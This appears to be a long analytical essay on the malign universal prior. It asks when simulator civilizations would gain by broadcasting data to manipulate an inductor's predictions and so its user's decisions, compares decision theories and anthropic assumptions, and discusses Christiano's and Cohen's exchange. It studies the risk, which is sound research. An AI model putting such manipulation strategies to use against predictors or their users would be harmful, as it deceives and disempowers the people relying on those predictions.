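Broadcasting might be worthwhile even if almost every civilization refuses to use the prior. Suppose that it takes one unit of the simulators' resources and would gain them a million units if every civilization used the prior. If the gain is proportional to the number of users, broadcasting is worthwhile as long as more than one civilization in a million uses the prior. General refusal could also undermine itself, because the prior is safer to use once simulators stop broadcasting, and any civilization that realizes this has a reason to go back to it. The symmetry holds only if civilizations that reason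 alike also resist going back.

### Manipulation and trade

Acausal trade, unlike manipulation, requires both parties to agree, at least in the sense that each acts on its model of what the other will do in return. The user in the worked example may never have heard of simulators and approves the project only because a number is above one half. The simulators offer nothing in return, and they benefit from the user's ignorance, because a user who knew where the 0.999 came from might disregard it.

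A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* described the malign prior as leading to unfavourable acausal trades. In the commenter's example, a civilization provably promises to run trillions of simulations of the user and to reward those who do what it wants. A user who concludes that 99.9% of their instances are in such simulations will comply. Another participant, apparently Wyeth, answered that users can suspect they are simulated without trading with the simulators. The commenter called such a belief the simplest type of acausal trade, but admitted that this framing was new and offered to drop it.

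The commenter's example is closer to trade than the worked example because it contains an offer that the user accepts. But the user expects a reward from whoever is running the simulation, which would be an ordinary causal transaction if the user were really inside the simulation. A user outside it gives something up and gets nothing. A clear case of acausal trade would require a user who knew they were outside the simulation and complied anyway, because the simulators would do something the user valued in the simulators' own universe.

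The two participants also disagreed about whether experience would correct the user's mistake. One, who seems to be Wyeth, argued that the user would learn from broken promises, though threats could stay credible longer because a user who obeys a threat never sees whether the simulators would have carried it out. The commenter objected that the user might already have done something irreversible, such as handing over all power.

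*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* considers a predictor that, unlike Solomonoff's, takes into account that it is a physical device and bases its predictions on which devices have received its data. Aliens could build many replicas of Earth and arrange for the inductors there to receive the same data, followed by a message of the aliens' choice. If there were 999 replicas for every original and the predictor weighted them all equally, it would expect the message with probability 0.999. A possible remedy is to give more weight to inductors whose predictions affect more of the universe, but aliens could exploit any error about which regions are important. The post compares this to trading acausally with aliens before knowing which resources you value, which it suggests can also be a bad idea.

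Trade is more plausible among the simulators themselves, since each can offer the others its restraint. Suppose 100 civilizations have equal weight and want different predictions, so their efforts would tend to cancel out. Xu suggests that each could act with a 1% chance and receive a hundredth of the resources in expectation. If the chances are independent, exactly one civilization acts about 37% of the time, none acts another 37% of the time, and two or more interfere with each other the remaining 26% of the time. They could do better by agreeing on a compromise and all pushing for it. Xu mentions acausal trade as a way to form such collectives, and Christiano thought it reasonably likely that civilizations would make bargains early in their history to avoid wasting resources. The user has no part in the bargain and may be harmed by it.

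### One influence under several names

Wyeth calls the simulators' universe Adversaria and the user's Predictoria, and writes that Adversaria may wish to "acausally influence Predictoria". Kosoy writes of an attacker, and a commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* refers to an "acausal attack". Christiano describes a civilization that comes to believe it lives inside the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior.

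Some of the difference is in wording. Wyeth's wording is compatible with the view that a technician who reversed the simulators' decision in a running inductor would change the prediction. "Acausally" accurately describes how the simulators learn of the user, and is misleading only if a reader takes it to deny the chain of events inside the computer. Christiano's "imagination" could cover both an inductor that runs the simulators and one that reasons about them. He combined the two when he described someone "reasoning about the output of a randomized Turing machine that I'm running on".

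The dispute over whether an inductor's belief depends on the simulators' decision is substantive, because the user in the table's last row would approve the project whatever the simulators decided. The dispute over the word "attack" is substantive too. Wyeth at first rejected the word, arguing that if a sound prior gives serious weight to the possibility of being in a simulation, we should too, and nobody has attacked anything. Wyeth changed position because Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that the predictor is an agent inside the universe. It therefore treats it as surprising that the data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet, and simulators gain weight by explaining this. We should not be surprised, because we already know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it. If this is right, the simulators are exploiting a mistake in the prior, and "attack"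 is a fair description. If the prior's weights were correct, a user who came to expect interference from simulators would just be well informed.

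## What causal decision theory tells the simulators

Simulators who could shift a prediction still have to decide whether it is worth the trouble. Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. David Lewis gave one of its standard formulations in 1981, and James Joyce defended the theory at book length in 1999. In Lewis's formulation, the agent divides its credence among hypotheses K about how the things it cares about depend causally on its act. The expected value of an act A is

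$$U(A) = \sum_K P(K)\,V(A,K)$$

where V(A, K) is the value of the result if the agent does A and K is true. The agent uses the same probabilities P(K) for every act it compares, so it gives an act no credit for being evidence of something good that the act doesn't cause.

For a civilization considering a broadcast, K has to include which instance of itself it is. An instance computed by a running inductor can cause the inductor's prediction, but a duplicate in its own universe cannot. Both have the same memories and observations, so the civilization needs a self-locating credence, which is the probability it assigns to being a particular one of these identical instances.

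### Newcomb's problem with a simulation

Causal decision theory is best known for its answer to Newcomb's problem, which is usually to take both boxes, because the predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the first box or left it empty, and the second always adds $1,000. Benford (2010) describes the problem as a clash between this dominance reasoning and maximizing expected utility, which favours taking only the first box. Newcomb, who worked with Benford, said he would take only the first box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

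Agents who take both boxes tend to leave poorer than those who take one. This prompts the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection, and *Newcomb University* cites Lewis and Joyce among the discussions of it. A common reply is that agents who take both boxes only ever had poor options, and choosing the better one is no embarrassment.

The recommendation can change if the predictor works by simulating the agent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that the agent, while deciding, cannot rule out being the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. FQxI's *Outside the Box* credits several researchers, including Radford Neal, with reaching this solution independently. The solution assumes that a good enough simulation of a brain would have experiences indistinguishable from the original's.

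*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* gives the agent a credence of 50% in being the simulation. If it is, taking one box causes its real counterpart to gain $1,000,000. If it is not, taking one box loses $1,000. The expected advantage of one box is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1{,}000{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500 \text{ dollars}$$

Even a credence of 1 in 1,000 would be enough, since the two options break even at 1 in 1,001. But the argument works only if the simulated agent cares about its counterpart's money, which *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes may be a weak point.

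Readers of Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated agent would find in the box, and why the predictor wouldn't end the simulation once it knew the choice. Neither question affects the calculation, because only the real agent's money counts, and the real and simulated agents need to be indistinguishable only until they choose. The predictor doesn't need certainty either. In an exchange about quantum randomness in the comments on *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), Aaronson pointed out that the predictor only has to calculate the probabilities of the agent's choices. But if the predictor reasons about the agent without simulating it, there is no simulated agent that the agent could be, and causal decision theory again recommends taking both boxes.

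### Eleven instances

Aaronson's reasoning carries over to simulators, although he was not writing about them. Suppose a civilization has one instance in a universe of its own and ten in the user's computer, each in a separate program. Both universes are real and have the same weight. Each instance that broadcasts uses resources worth c. If the ten instances in the user's computer broadcast, the prediction leads the user to do something that the civilization values at b, and each of the ten contributes a tenth of that. The instance in its own universe also uses these resources if it broadcasts, but it doesn't affect anyone's prediction.

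All eleven have the same evidence, so each gives a credence of 10/11 to being run. The expected net gain from broadcasting is

$$\frac{10}{11}\times\frac{b}{10} - c = \frac{b}{11} - c$$

Causal decision theory therefore recommends broadcasting if b exceeds 11c. If b is 15c, for example, the expected net gain is about 0.36c. The civilization only has to assign a high enough probability to being in a place where its own broadcast has an effect, without believing that its decision affects the other ten instances.

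The result depends on how the inductor runs its programs. If it computes the universe once and applies ten output rules to that single computation, there are only two instances. Each instance's credence that the inductor is running it falls to 1/2, but an instance that the inductor runs now produces all of b, so broadcasting is worthwhile if b exceeds 2c. The threshold is lower because fewer instances incur c, though the user sees the same prediction in both cases.

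As in Newcomb's problem, the civilization must also care about something outside its own surroundings. The instances being run gain nothing from the user's act if they value only what happens inside the universe their program computes. Paul Christiano imagined simulators who value something like human flourishing wherever it occurs, and the calculation works for them even if they have no special concern for a counterpart.

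### When the universes are rivals

The civilization may instead be unsure which universe exists. Suppose it thinks two possibilities are equally likely a priori. In one, its own universe exists and contains one instance of the civilization. In the other, the user's universe exists and ten instances of the civilization are run there. Its credence that it is being run then depends on how it treats the fact that it exists, and philosophers have two main proposals for this.

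- **The self-sampling assumption**, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, tells an observer to reason as if it were a random member of its reference class, meaning the observers it could have turned out to be. A universe gets no extra credence just because it contains more of them.
- **The self-indication assumption** tells an observer to favour possibilities in proportion to how many observers in its situation they contain.

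If the reference class contains only instances of the civilization, the self-sampling assumption leaves the odds equal. The civilization's credence that it is being run is then 1/2, the expected benefit is b/20, and the threshold is 20c. The self-indication assumption multiplies the odds of the user's universe by ten, which restores the credence to 10/11 and the threshold to 11c.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the answer also depends on who else is in the reference class. Suppose it includes 90 other civilizations in the user's universe. A random member of the class in that universe would be one of the simulators only a tenth of the time, so finding oneself to be a simulator is evidence for the universe that contains nobody else. The credence that one is being run falls to 1/11.

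| Situation | Credence of being run | Expected benefit | Broadcast if b exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| both universes are real | 10/11 | b/11 | 11c |
| rivals, self-indication | 10/11 | b/11 | 11c |
| rivals, self-sampling, simulators only | 1/2 | b/20 | 20c |
| rivals, self-sampling, 90 others in the user's universe | 1/11 | b/110 | 110c |

Bostrom's assumption doesn't specify which reference class to use. An observer can accept it and still hold, for instance, that they could not have been a chimpanzee, or even someone in a red jacket. Two civilizations with identical values and the same causal decision theory could therefore disagree about broadcasting because they chose different reference classes.

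### When nobody runs the simulators

An inductor that only reasons about programs doesn't run any instance of the civilization on the user's computer. If the civilization knows this, its credence that it is being run there is 0, so its expected net gain from broadcasting is −c. Causal decision theory then never recommends broadcasting if c > 0, however large b is. The inductor can prove what the simulators will do, but this makes no difference because the proof depends on the program's text, which is already fixed when they broadcast.

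Christiano described a case in between. A user who mostly reasons about the universal prior might still simulate the early history of some civilizations to check whether they commit to broadcasting. An early civilization could then be in one of those simulations, which would give it an ordinary causal reason to commit. He thought this was in some sense the most robust version of the manipulation argument.

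The arithmetic supports him. Let the user run ten simulations that stop soon after the moment of commitment, and let each commitment contribute a tenth of b. A run instance never lives long enough to pay for a broadcast, so only the instance in its own universe pays c. The expected net gain from committing is

$$\frac{10}{11}\times\frac{b}{10} - \frac{1}{11}\times c = \frac{b-c}{11}$$

Committing is therefore worthwhile as long as b is larger than c. But the commitment has to be binding, because by the time the civilization is ready to broadcast, it knows it has outlived every simulation, and under causal decision theory it should then keep its resources. If the user expects it to back out, the early commitment achieves nothing.

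### Cohen's equivalence claim

In his exchange with Christiano, Michael Cohen argued that a civilization can equally well ask how likely its own Turing machine is to output what the civilization wants, or how its behaviour would change the outputs of all the machines that contain it, with each machine weighted by the prior. He found the first question easier to think about because it keeps the focus on how little an inhabitant knows about its own machine.

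The eleven instances can stand in for his weighted machines. When both universes are real, the causal calculation gives b/11 − c, and adding up the results for all eleven instances gives b − 11c. The second is eleven times the first, so the two calculations always recommend the same act. They also agree for rival universes under the self-indication assumption, but they can conflict under the self-sampling assumption. For example, if b is 15c and the reference class contains only simulators, the causal calculation gives −0.25c, while averaging the total results in the two universes gives 2c.

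The equivalence also fails when the instances' contributions aren't additive. In a version of the earlier worked example, ten programs of equal weight together have 1,024 times the weight of the intended program. The first broadcast raises the predicted probability of a 1 from 0 to 0.99, while the tenth raises it by only about 0.0001. The user approves the project whenever the probability exceeds one half, so one broadcast is enough, and an instance that expects another to broadcast has no causal reason to do so itself.

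This leaves a causal civilization without a stable answer. If it leans towards broadcasting, that is evidence that the other instances will broadcast, which makes its own broadcast worthless, but if it leans towards refraining, that is evidence that they won't, and its broadcast then has an expected benefit of 10b/11. Causal decision theory has the same trouble with a traveller who believes that Death has predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there, so he always has a reason to go to the other one. Some defenders let the agent settle where it is indifferent between its options. If c is a hundredth of b, the civilization is indifferent when it is about 99% confident that the others will broadcast. Considering all eleven instances together gives b − 11c without this instability.

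The same distinction explains a disagreement about Christiano's suggestion that simulators could save resources by broadcasting with only 1% probability. Cohen compared this to buying a pair of $100 shoes with 1% probability, which lowers the expected price to $1 but also leaves the buyer with only a 1% chance of getting the shoes. Cohen is right about a single instance with settled expectations about the others, since its expected effect and its expected use of resources fall in the same proportion. Christiano had in mind the saving from many instances following the same policy, when a few broadcasts are enough to dominate the prediction.

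With a reasoning inductor, the two calculations give different results. The only instance is the one in its own universe, and if the inductor correctly works out what that instance does, broadcasting yields b − c. A causal decision theorist counts only −c. Cohen's equivalence therefore holds for causal decision theory only if a machine runs the instances, their effects add up, and the civilization's self-locating credence matches the weights.

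### What the inhabitants know about their output rule

The discussion so far has assumed that every run instance is in a program that reads its broadcast. Cohen thought that a civilization had almost no reason to expect this, because it cannot observe what the machine computing its universe writes as output. A machine with ten internal states, an input tape and two work tapes has 80 output instructions. Each can write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, so there are $3^{80}$, or about $10^{38}$, possible output rules. Cohen argued that intelligence does not help the civilization identify the machine's rule, because no evidence distinguishes the possible rules. He later allowed that writing a 1,000-bit string somewhere prominent would make that string slightly more likely to appear in the output, since the output is probably simple to describe given the world it comes from.

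Christiano replied that none of those $3^{80}$ rules reads a camera's data either. A rule that did would need many extra states, so the fair comparison is with rules that have those extra states. He supposed that a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of them read a particular camera and that perhaps $2^{-600}$ read the highest-energy events in the universe, which a civilization could control. In a universe like the Game of Life, the camera's data would be magnetized patches on a moving hard drive, each made of a great many cells, and reading them would be far more complex than reading one fixed cell at successive moments.

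This is a good reply to the question of which programs dominate the user's prediction. On Christiano's figures, the broadcast has $2^{400}$ times the weight of the camera. But a causal civilization also has to compare benefit with cost, and the output rules it cannot control affect that comparison. Suppose the inductor runs another 990 instances whose output rules ignore the broadcast. Only ten of the 1,001 instances now affect anything, so the expected benefit of broadcasting is b/1001 and the threshold rises from 11c to 1,001c. If only one run instance in $2^{600}$ had an output rule that read the broadcast, b would have to exceed $2^{600}c$.

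An inductor can reduce this number by stopping each program once its output contradicts the data. Many rules start writing long before a civilization appears, so the inductor would stop those programs before computing their inhabitants. Christiano also expected broadcasts to take very few resources. Still, Cohen's objection is stronger against a causal civilization than against the claim that broadcasts would dominate the prior, because every instance that broadcasts to no effect still uses resources to do so.

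### Does a simulated instance count fully?

Counting to eleven assumes that a run instance is as likely to be "me" as the instance in its own universe. Leuenberger (2021) argues in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* that the universal prior itself gives simulated minds much less weight. Leuenberger imagines a broke philosopher who talks by video to a perfect simulation of himself, and neither can tell which is the original. If the original leaves by a red door, he receives money, but if the simulation leaves by it, the simulation suffers a torturous death. Leaving by a blue door pays the original nothing and ends the simulation painlessly.

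Leuenberger compares the shortest programs that would output the philosopher's experience as the original and as a simulation. Such a program computes the universe, finds the right brain or computer, works out from its physics what the mind is doing, and derives the experience from that. The motion of electric charges in a brain comes close to describing the neurons' activity, but for a simulation the program also has to decode the software that represents the neurons. If this takes δ extra bits, the odds of being the original are $2^{\delta}$ to 1. Twenty bits make it about a million to one, and Leuenberger thinks the true figure is much larger, so the philosopher takes the red door. The choice would be harder if the simulation ran on efficient hardware built to resemble a brain.

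Applied to the eleven instances, this gives each run instance $2^{-\delta}$ times the weight of the one in its own universe. Causal decision theory then recommends broadcasting only if

$$b > (2^{\delta} + 10)\,c$$

With δ at 0 this is the original threshold of 11c, and with δ at 20 it is more than a million times c. The gap might be larger for simulators than for the philosopher. Both versions of the philosopher are in the same universe, so its laws add the same length to the program that picks out each one. A program that picks out a run instance of the simulators has to specify the user's universe and then find the computer in it, whereas a program that picks out the other instance has to specify only the simulators' own universe, which is simple by assumption. So the simplicity that gives simulators weight in the universal prior could also make them confident that nobody is running them.

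*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* reconstructs a related argument by the blogger cube_flipper against computationalism, the view that what a system experiences depends only on the computations it performs. To work out what a computer is experiencing, one has to interpret its electrical components as logic gates, the gates as machine code, and the machine code as further layers of software. Each layer lengthens the description, so Solomonoff induction should favour theories that identify experience with something physical, such as a pattern in the electromagnetic field. The essay presents the argument favourably but does not accept its conclusion. It suggests that there is probably a short general definition of what it means for a physical system to implement a computation, which would shorten the description of the layers. But nobody has found one, and the essay acknowledges that the right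 definition might be uncomputable.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined using the universal prior for self-locating credence, an idea that Wei Dai originated and has since rejected. The approach has some attractions, such as handling infinite numbers of observers. But it also implies that one of two people with identical experiences can be much more likely to be you because that person's location is simpler to specify, which Carlsmith finds very unappealing. He also doubts that anyone knows what the shortest programs would look like. They might not divide neatly into a part that computes a world and a part that finds somebody in it, and if they don't, estimates of δ like Leuenberger's have little support.

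Leuenberger's argument has an awkward consequence even if the estimate is right. The simulated philosopher reasons as the original does, so it also takes the red door and suffers the torturous death. In the eleven-instance problem, all eleven would likewise conclude that they are almost certainly not being run and refrain from broadcasting. But their broadcasts would have moved the user's prediction whether or not the run instances had any experiences. The ten in the computer are mistaken about where they are, and if b is 15c, the civilization as a whole misses a net gain of 4c.

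## What evidential, functional and updateless decision theory tell the simulators

Under causal decision theory, each of the eleven instances considers only what its own broadcast might cause. An instance that follows evidential, functional or updateless decision theory also takes into account what the others do.

- **Evidential decision theory** recommends the act that the agent would be happiest to learn it had chosen. It counts everything for which the act is evidence, whether or not the act causes it.
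- **Functional decision theory** asks what would follow if the agent's decision procedure D returned a given answer everywhere that D occurs.
- **Updateless decision theory** evaluates whole policies, which are rules that give an act for every possible observation. The agent picks the policy that looks best by the probabilities it started with, and follows it regardless of what it has since observed.

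In symbols, the evidential value of an act A is

$$V(A) = \sum_w P(w \mid A)\,V(w)$$

where w ranges over the ways the world might be. As Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, point out, functional theory agrees with evidential theory about Newcomb's problem, where both recommend taking one box.

Suppose first that both universes are real and the inductor runs its programs. All eleven instances reason identically, so if one broadcasts, they all do. An evidential agent therefore expects b − 11c from broadcasting and 0 from refraining. A functional agent gets the same figures by supposing that D returns "broadcast", and an updateless agent gets them by comparing the two policies. All three theories recommend broadcasting if b exceeds 11c, as causal decision theory does.

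The agreement is less complete than it looks, because these three calculations don't use a self-locating credence. The total is b − 11c whichever instance the agent is. Leuenberger's discount for simulated minds could raise the causal threshold to more than a million times c, but it leaves the threshold here at 11c. The instability that causal agents faced also disappears. Even if a single broadcast is enough to sway the user, the agent compares all eleven broadcasting with none broadcasting, so it doesn't need to guess what the others will do.

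### When the inductor only reasons

When a reasoning inductor correctly works out what the simulators do, all three theories count the whole b − c and recommend broadcasting if b exceeds c, whereas causal decision theory never does.

This verdict requires a connection between the choice and the inductor's conclusion, but for an evidential agent the connection can be imperfect. If the inductor's guess is right nine times in ten, broadcasting raises the probability of a favourable guess from 0.1 to 0.9. The expected gain is then 0.8b − c, so the threshold for b rises to 1.25c.

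Evidential and functional decision theory can disagree if the inductor has only statistics on how often civilizations broadcast. A civilization that doesn't know this frequency may treat its own choice as evidence about it. For example, if deciding to broadcast raises its probability that broadcasting is common, and that the inductor therefore predicts it, from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected evidential gain is 0.2b − c, which is positive when b exceeds 5c. A functional agent counts no gain, since the inductor would have the same statistics if D returned "refrain". The evidential argument also fails once the civilization learns the frequency, because its choice is then no longer evidence about it.

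Christiano regarded this connection as the likely centre of disagreement about simulators whom nobody runs. If few civilizations' reasoning leads them to broadcast, the programs that contain broadcasting civilizations have less weight. If only one civilization in 1,024 broadcasts, the reduction is equivalent to ten bits, which cancels the 990-bit program's advantage over the 1,000-bit intended program. If none do, the argument for a malign prior fails, at least for inductors that only reason. The simulators' decision theory therefore affects what a user should expect from the prior, as well as what the simulators should do.

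A civilization that follows causal decision theory could reach the same threshold only if it gave some credence to being an instance that exists only in the inductor's reasoning. If it gave equal credence to being that imagined instance, which produces b, and the real one, which loses c, it would expect (b − c)/2. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines the general strategy of adjusting self-locating beliefs so that causal theory recommends the policy that was best in advance. But giving credence to being the imagined instance is a large concession to make to keep causal theory, since the civilization knows that nobody is running that instance.

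### Rival universes and double counting

Now return to the rival universes, only one of which exists, and which are equally likely a priori. An evidential agent with credence p in the user's universe, where the ten run instances produce b and use up 10c, expects

$$p\,(b - 10c) - (1-p)\,c$$

from broadcasting. Under the self-sampling assumption, with only simulators in the reference class, p is 1/2 and the threshold is 11c. Under the self-indication assumption, p is 10/11 and the threshold is 10.1c.

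An updateless agent keeps the prior probabilities and gets a threshold of 11c, so the evidential agent who uses self-indication is too eager. It counts the ten instances twice. Self-indication makes the user's universe ten times as probable because it contains ten instances, and evidential theory then adds up the results for all ten. The thresholds for each combination of theories are as follows.

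| | Counts only its own effect (causal) | Counts all ten instances (evidential) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling: equal odds | 20c | 11c |
| Self-indication: odds of ten to one | 11c | 10.1c |

The number of instances should enter the calculation once, either through the probabilities or through the results. A causal agent who uses self-sampling leaves it out and so demands 20c. An evidential agent who uses self-sampling also gets the wrong threshold if the reference class is wider. With 90 other civilizations in the user's universe, p falls to 1/11 and the threshold rises to 20c.

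The thresholds 10.1c and 11c are close only because most of the loss falls in the same universe as the benefit. If the user instead runs only Christiano's short simulations of early commitment, the correct threshold is c. Double counting lowers it to c/10, so a civilization would commit to a plan whose expected loss, under its prior probabilities, is up to ten times the expected gain.

Christiano gives an example without simulators. An agent thinks a mathematical statement has a 50% chance of being true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time confirms it. Someone offers a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. This is a bad bet at 99% confidence. But suppose that N copies of the agent across a vast universe have each consulted such a calculator, and the agent cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99N of them have seen it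 confirmed and would win the bet. If it is false, only 0.01N have, and they would lose $10N between them. An evidential agent who has already updated to 99% expects

$$0.99 \times 0.99N - 0.01 \times 10N \approx 0.88N \text{ dollars}$$

and accepts. Using the original 50% instead gives a loss of about $4.5N. Christiano concludes that an evidential agent of this kind should not update before calculating, because the calculation already takes account of how many copies saw the same thing.

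A commenter on this example gives an extreme case of the error. An agent can pay $10 for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for charity, and can cheaply create 1,000 copies of itself in its present state of mind. If it plans to make the copies only after a win, self-indication raises its credence in winning from 1% to 91%, so it values the ticket at $91 even though the copies don't improve the odds.

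### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have studied the same interaction through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Halfers think her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, and thirders think it should be 1/3. In this problem, halfers reason by self-sampling and thirders by self-indication.

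Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, turns this into a decision problem. At every waking, Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she plans on Sunday to maximize her total gain, a price of £x gives her

$$\tfrac12 \times 2(1-x) - \tfrac12 \times x = 1 - \tfrac32 x$$

and she should buy at any price below about 67p. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer would both follow this plan after waking. A causal halfer would pay only up to 50p, while an evidential thirder would pay up to 80p. The pattern matches the simulators' thresholds.

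Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, argues that causal decision theorists should therefore be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. The thesis chapter, "Putting a Value on Beauty", became a published article in 2010. Briggs's Thirder Rule gives a possible world W the credence

$$P(W) = \frac{P_0(W)\,N_W}{\sum_{W'} P_0(W')\,N_{W'}}$$

where P₀ is the credence based only on evidence about what the world is like, and N is the number of places in a world where the agent might be. The Halfer Rule uses P₀ unchanged. For the simulators' rival universes, the Thirder Rule gives 10/11 and the Halfer Rule gives 1/2.

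Part of Briggs's case rests on Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Christopher Hitchcock's Dutch book works against a causal halfer. On Sunday she takes a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking she takes another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 but loses $10 twice, so she is $5 down either way. Slightly better payoffs make each bet attractive to her. An evidential halfer avoids the Dutch book because she realizes that accepting the second bet means losing $20 if the coin landed tails.

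An evidential thirder can lose in a similar way. Suppose she bets 62p on heads at even odds on Sunday, then buys Armstrong's coupon for 75p whenever she wakes. She loses 13p overall if the coin lands heads and 12p if it lands tails.

However, *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer 2015) gives a case in which evidential agents lose whether they are halfers or thirders. The case works only if an agent's choice is evidence about what she does in situations where she has different but symmetric information.

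The simulators could easily be in such a situation. Suppose each instance has seen a random digit. The ten instances in the user's universe have seen the ten digits once each, while the rival universe has only one instance. An instance that sees a 7 learns that its universe contains an instance that sees a 7. This is certain in the user's universe and has a probability of one in ten in the other. Under the Halfer Rule, the odds are then ten to one in favour of the user's universe. If the instance also treats its choice as evidence about the instances with other digits, it counts those instances twice and its threshold falls to 10.1c. Briggs notes that irrelevant details can change which choice is best under the Halfer Rule in this way, and counts that in favour of the Thirder Rule.

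Causal thirders have limits too. According to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), they always maximize their total expected payout in additive problems, where the payoffs from separate decisions add up. In other problems, they can have difficulty coordinating with themselves, as the causal simulators did when a single broadcast was enough.

Armstrong's own proposal, anthropic decision theory, avoids self-locating credences. An agent who follows it uses the probabilities that an outsider would assign to each world, and looks for self-confirming linkings between its decision and others'. A linking is a restriction on which joint decisions are possible, such as "we will both decide the same way". It is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For the rival universes, the theory gives a threshold of 11c. Armstrong describes the theory as the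 anthropic version of updateless and functional decision theory.

Armstrong's method lets the simulators decide without first settling the dispute between halfers and thirders. That dispute is still open, and *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) offers a new argument against one kind of halfer. But the method requires the simulators to know what they value. A Beauty who cares about the average gain of her waking selves, rather than the total, should pay only 50p for the coupon. The simulators' threshold of 11c likewise assumes that they add up the resources used by every instance.

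### Broadcasting for a universe that does not exist

The theories differ most when the universes are rivals and the inductor reasons about the civilization without running it. The user's universe then contains no instance of the civilization, so an evidential agent who updates on its own existence rules that universe out, expects broadcasting to yield −c, and does not broadcast. Self-sampling and self-indication give the same result, because both rule out universes that contain no instance of the agent.

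An updateless agent still gives each universe a probability of 1/2. If the simulators' universe is real, the policy of broadcasting loses c. If the user's universe is real, the inductor computes that D returns "broadcast" and the user does what the civilization wanted, so the policy gains b without losing c. The expected value is (b − c)/2, so the agent broadcasts if b exceeds c.

Functional theory, as defined above, specifies what to suppose about D but not whether the agent should first update on its own existence. If the agent does update, functional theory gives the same verdicts as evidential theory in all four versions of the problem. Otherwise it agrees with updateless theory, and Armstrong classifies it as updateless. The table gives the level that b must exceed for each theory to recommend broadcasting when the reference class contains only simulators.

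| Theory | Both real, run | Both real, reasoned about | Rivals, run | Rivals, reasoned about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, self-indication | 11c | never | 11c | never |
| Causal, self-sampling | 11c | never | 20c | never |
| Evidential or updating functional, self-indication | 11c | c | 10.1c | never |
| Evidential or updating functional, self-sampling | 11c | c | 11c | never |
| Updateless, or functional without updating | 11c | c | 11c | c |

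The updateless verdict in the last column is hard to accept. The civilization knows that its own universe exists, which by stipulation means that the user's does not. It spends c for certain, and nobody who exists benefits. The policy was a good gamble in advance, but the civilization already knows that it has lost, and it had no earlier self who could have agreed to the gamble before learning which universe was real.

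Armstrong answers the last point by arguing that if two problems have identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should make the same decision in both, however each problem arose. On this view, the simulators should do what they would have done if a common ancestor had planned for both universes. Someone who rejects updateless theory in this case can reply that the ancestor's absence matters because nobody ever accepted the risk.

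Christiano questions whether the evidential agent is right to rule out the user's universe. If something there is perfectly correlated with your decision, it's unclear in what sense you don't exist there. On that view, the user's universe would stay in the calculation as long as the inductor works out what D returns, and evidential theory would also give a threshold of c. Christiano suspects that such cases are confusing because people misuse the word "exist".

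### Christiano's randomized policy

In the cases so far, the simulators either broadcast or refrain. Christiano suggests that they broadcast with only a small probability q, which multiplies both what they expect to give up and their weight in the prior by q. As before, a probability of 1% reduces that weight by about 7 bits.

Suppose the simulators' program would have 1,000 times the weight of the intended program if they always broadcast. Their share of the prediction (the probability that the inductor gives to the bit they want) then varies with q as follows.

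| Probability of broadcasting | Share of the prediction | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | c |
| 1/2 | 99.8% | c/2 |
| 1/100 | 90.9% | c/100 |
| 1/1000 | 50% | c/1000 |

Suppose a reasoning inductor, with both universes real, and simulators whose benefit is b times their share of the prediction. If b is a tenth of c, the simulators lose about 0.9c by always broadcasting but gain about 0.08c by broadcasting with 1% probability. Broadcasting with probability q gives them a net gain when b is above a threshold, which approaches c/1000 as q gets smaller.

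Christiano argued that randomizing between two policies can be worth more to the simulators than either policy alone, because their influence isn't linear in their weight. Never broadcasting gives them a share of 0 and always broadcasting gives them 99.9%. The average of those shares is about 50%, but broadcasting half the time gives them 99.8%, because the inductor responds to the probability of broadcasting and not just to how one coin lands. Christiano was replying to Cohen, who held that randomizing reduces what the simulators give up and what they gain together, and could not see how it could beat both policies. Cohen would be right about most decisions, because the value of a random mixture is usually the average of the values of its parts.

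This reply works only for an agent that evaluates policies. Suppose the simulators have adopted the 1% policy, b is a tenth of c, and the random draw now tells them to broadcast. For an evidential agent who updates on the draw, the expected cost of broadcasting rises from c/100 to c. Even a 90.9% share of the prediction is worth only 0.09c, so the agent declines. An inductor that can work this out will predict that the agent declines after every such draw, and the simulators will have no influence. An updateless agent broadcasts because the policy was worth adopting before the draw. Other agents would have to bind themselves to the policy in advance.

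Cohen also doubted that goal-directed agents would randomize in the way Christiano described. Someone who gives 1% of their concern to a project does not normally pursue it single-mindedly 1% of the time. His estimates implied that only about one civilization in a million would imitate important data and then deviate. Christiano found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He argued that if the simulators' program is X bits shorter than the intended one, acting with probability 2^(−X) is enough to match the intended program's weight, so a sceptic has to explain why the simulators wouldn't act with even that probability.

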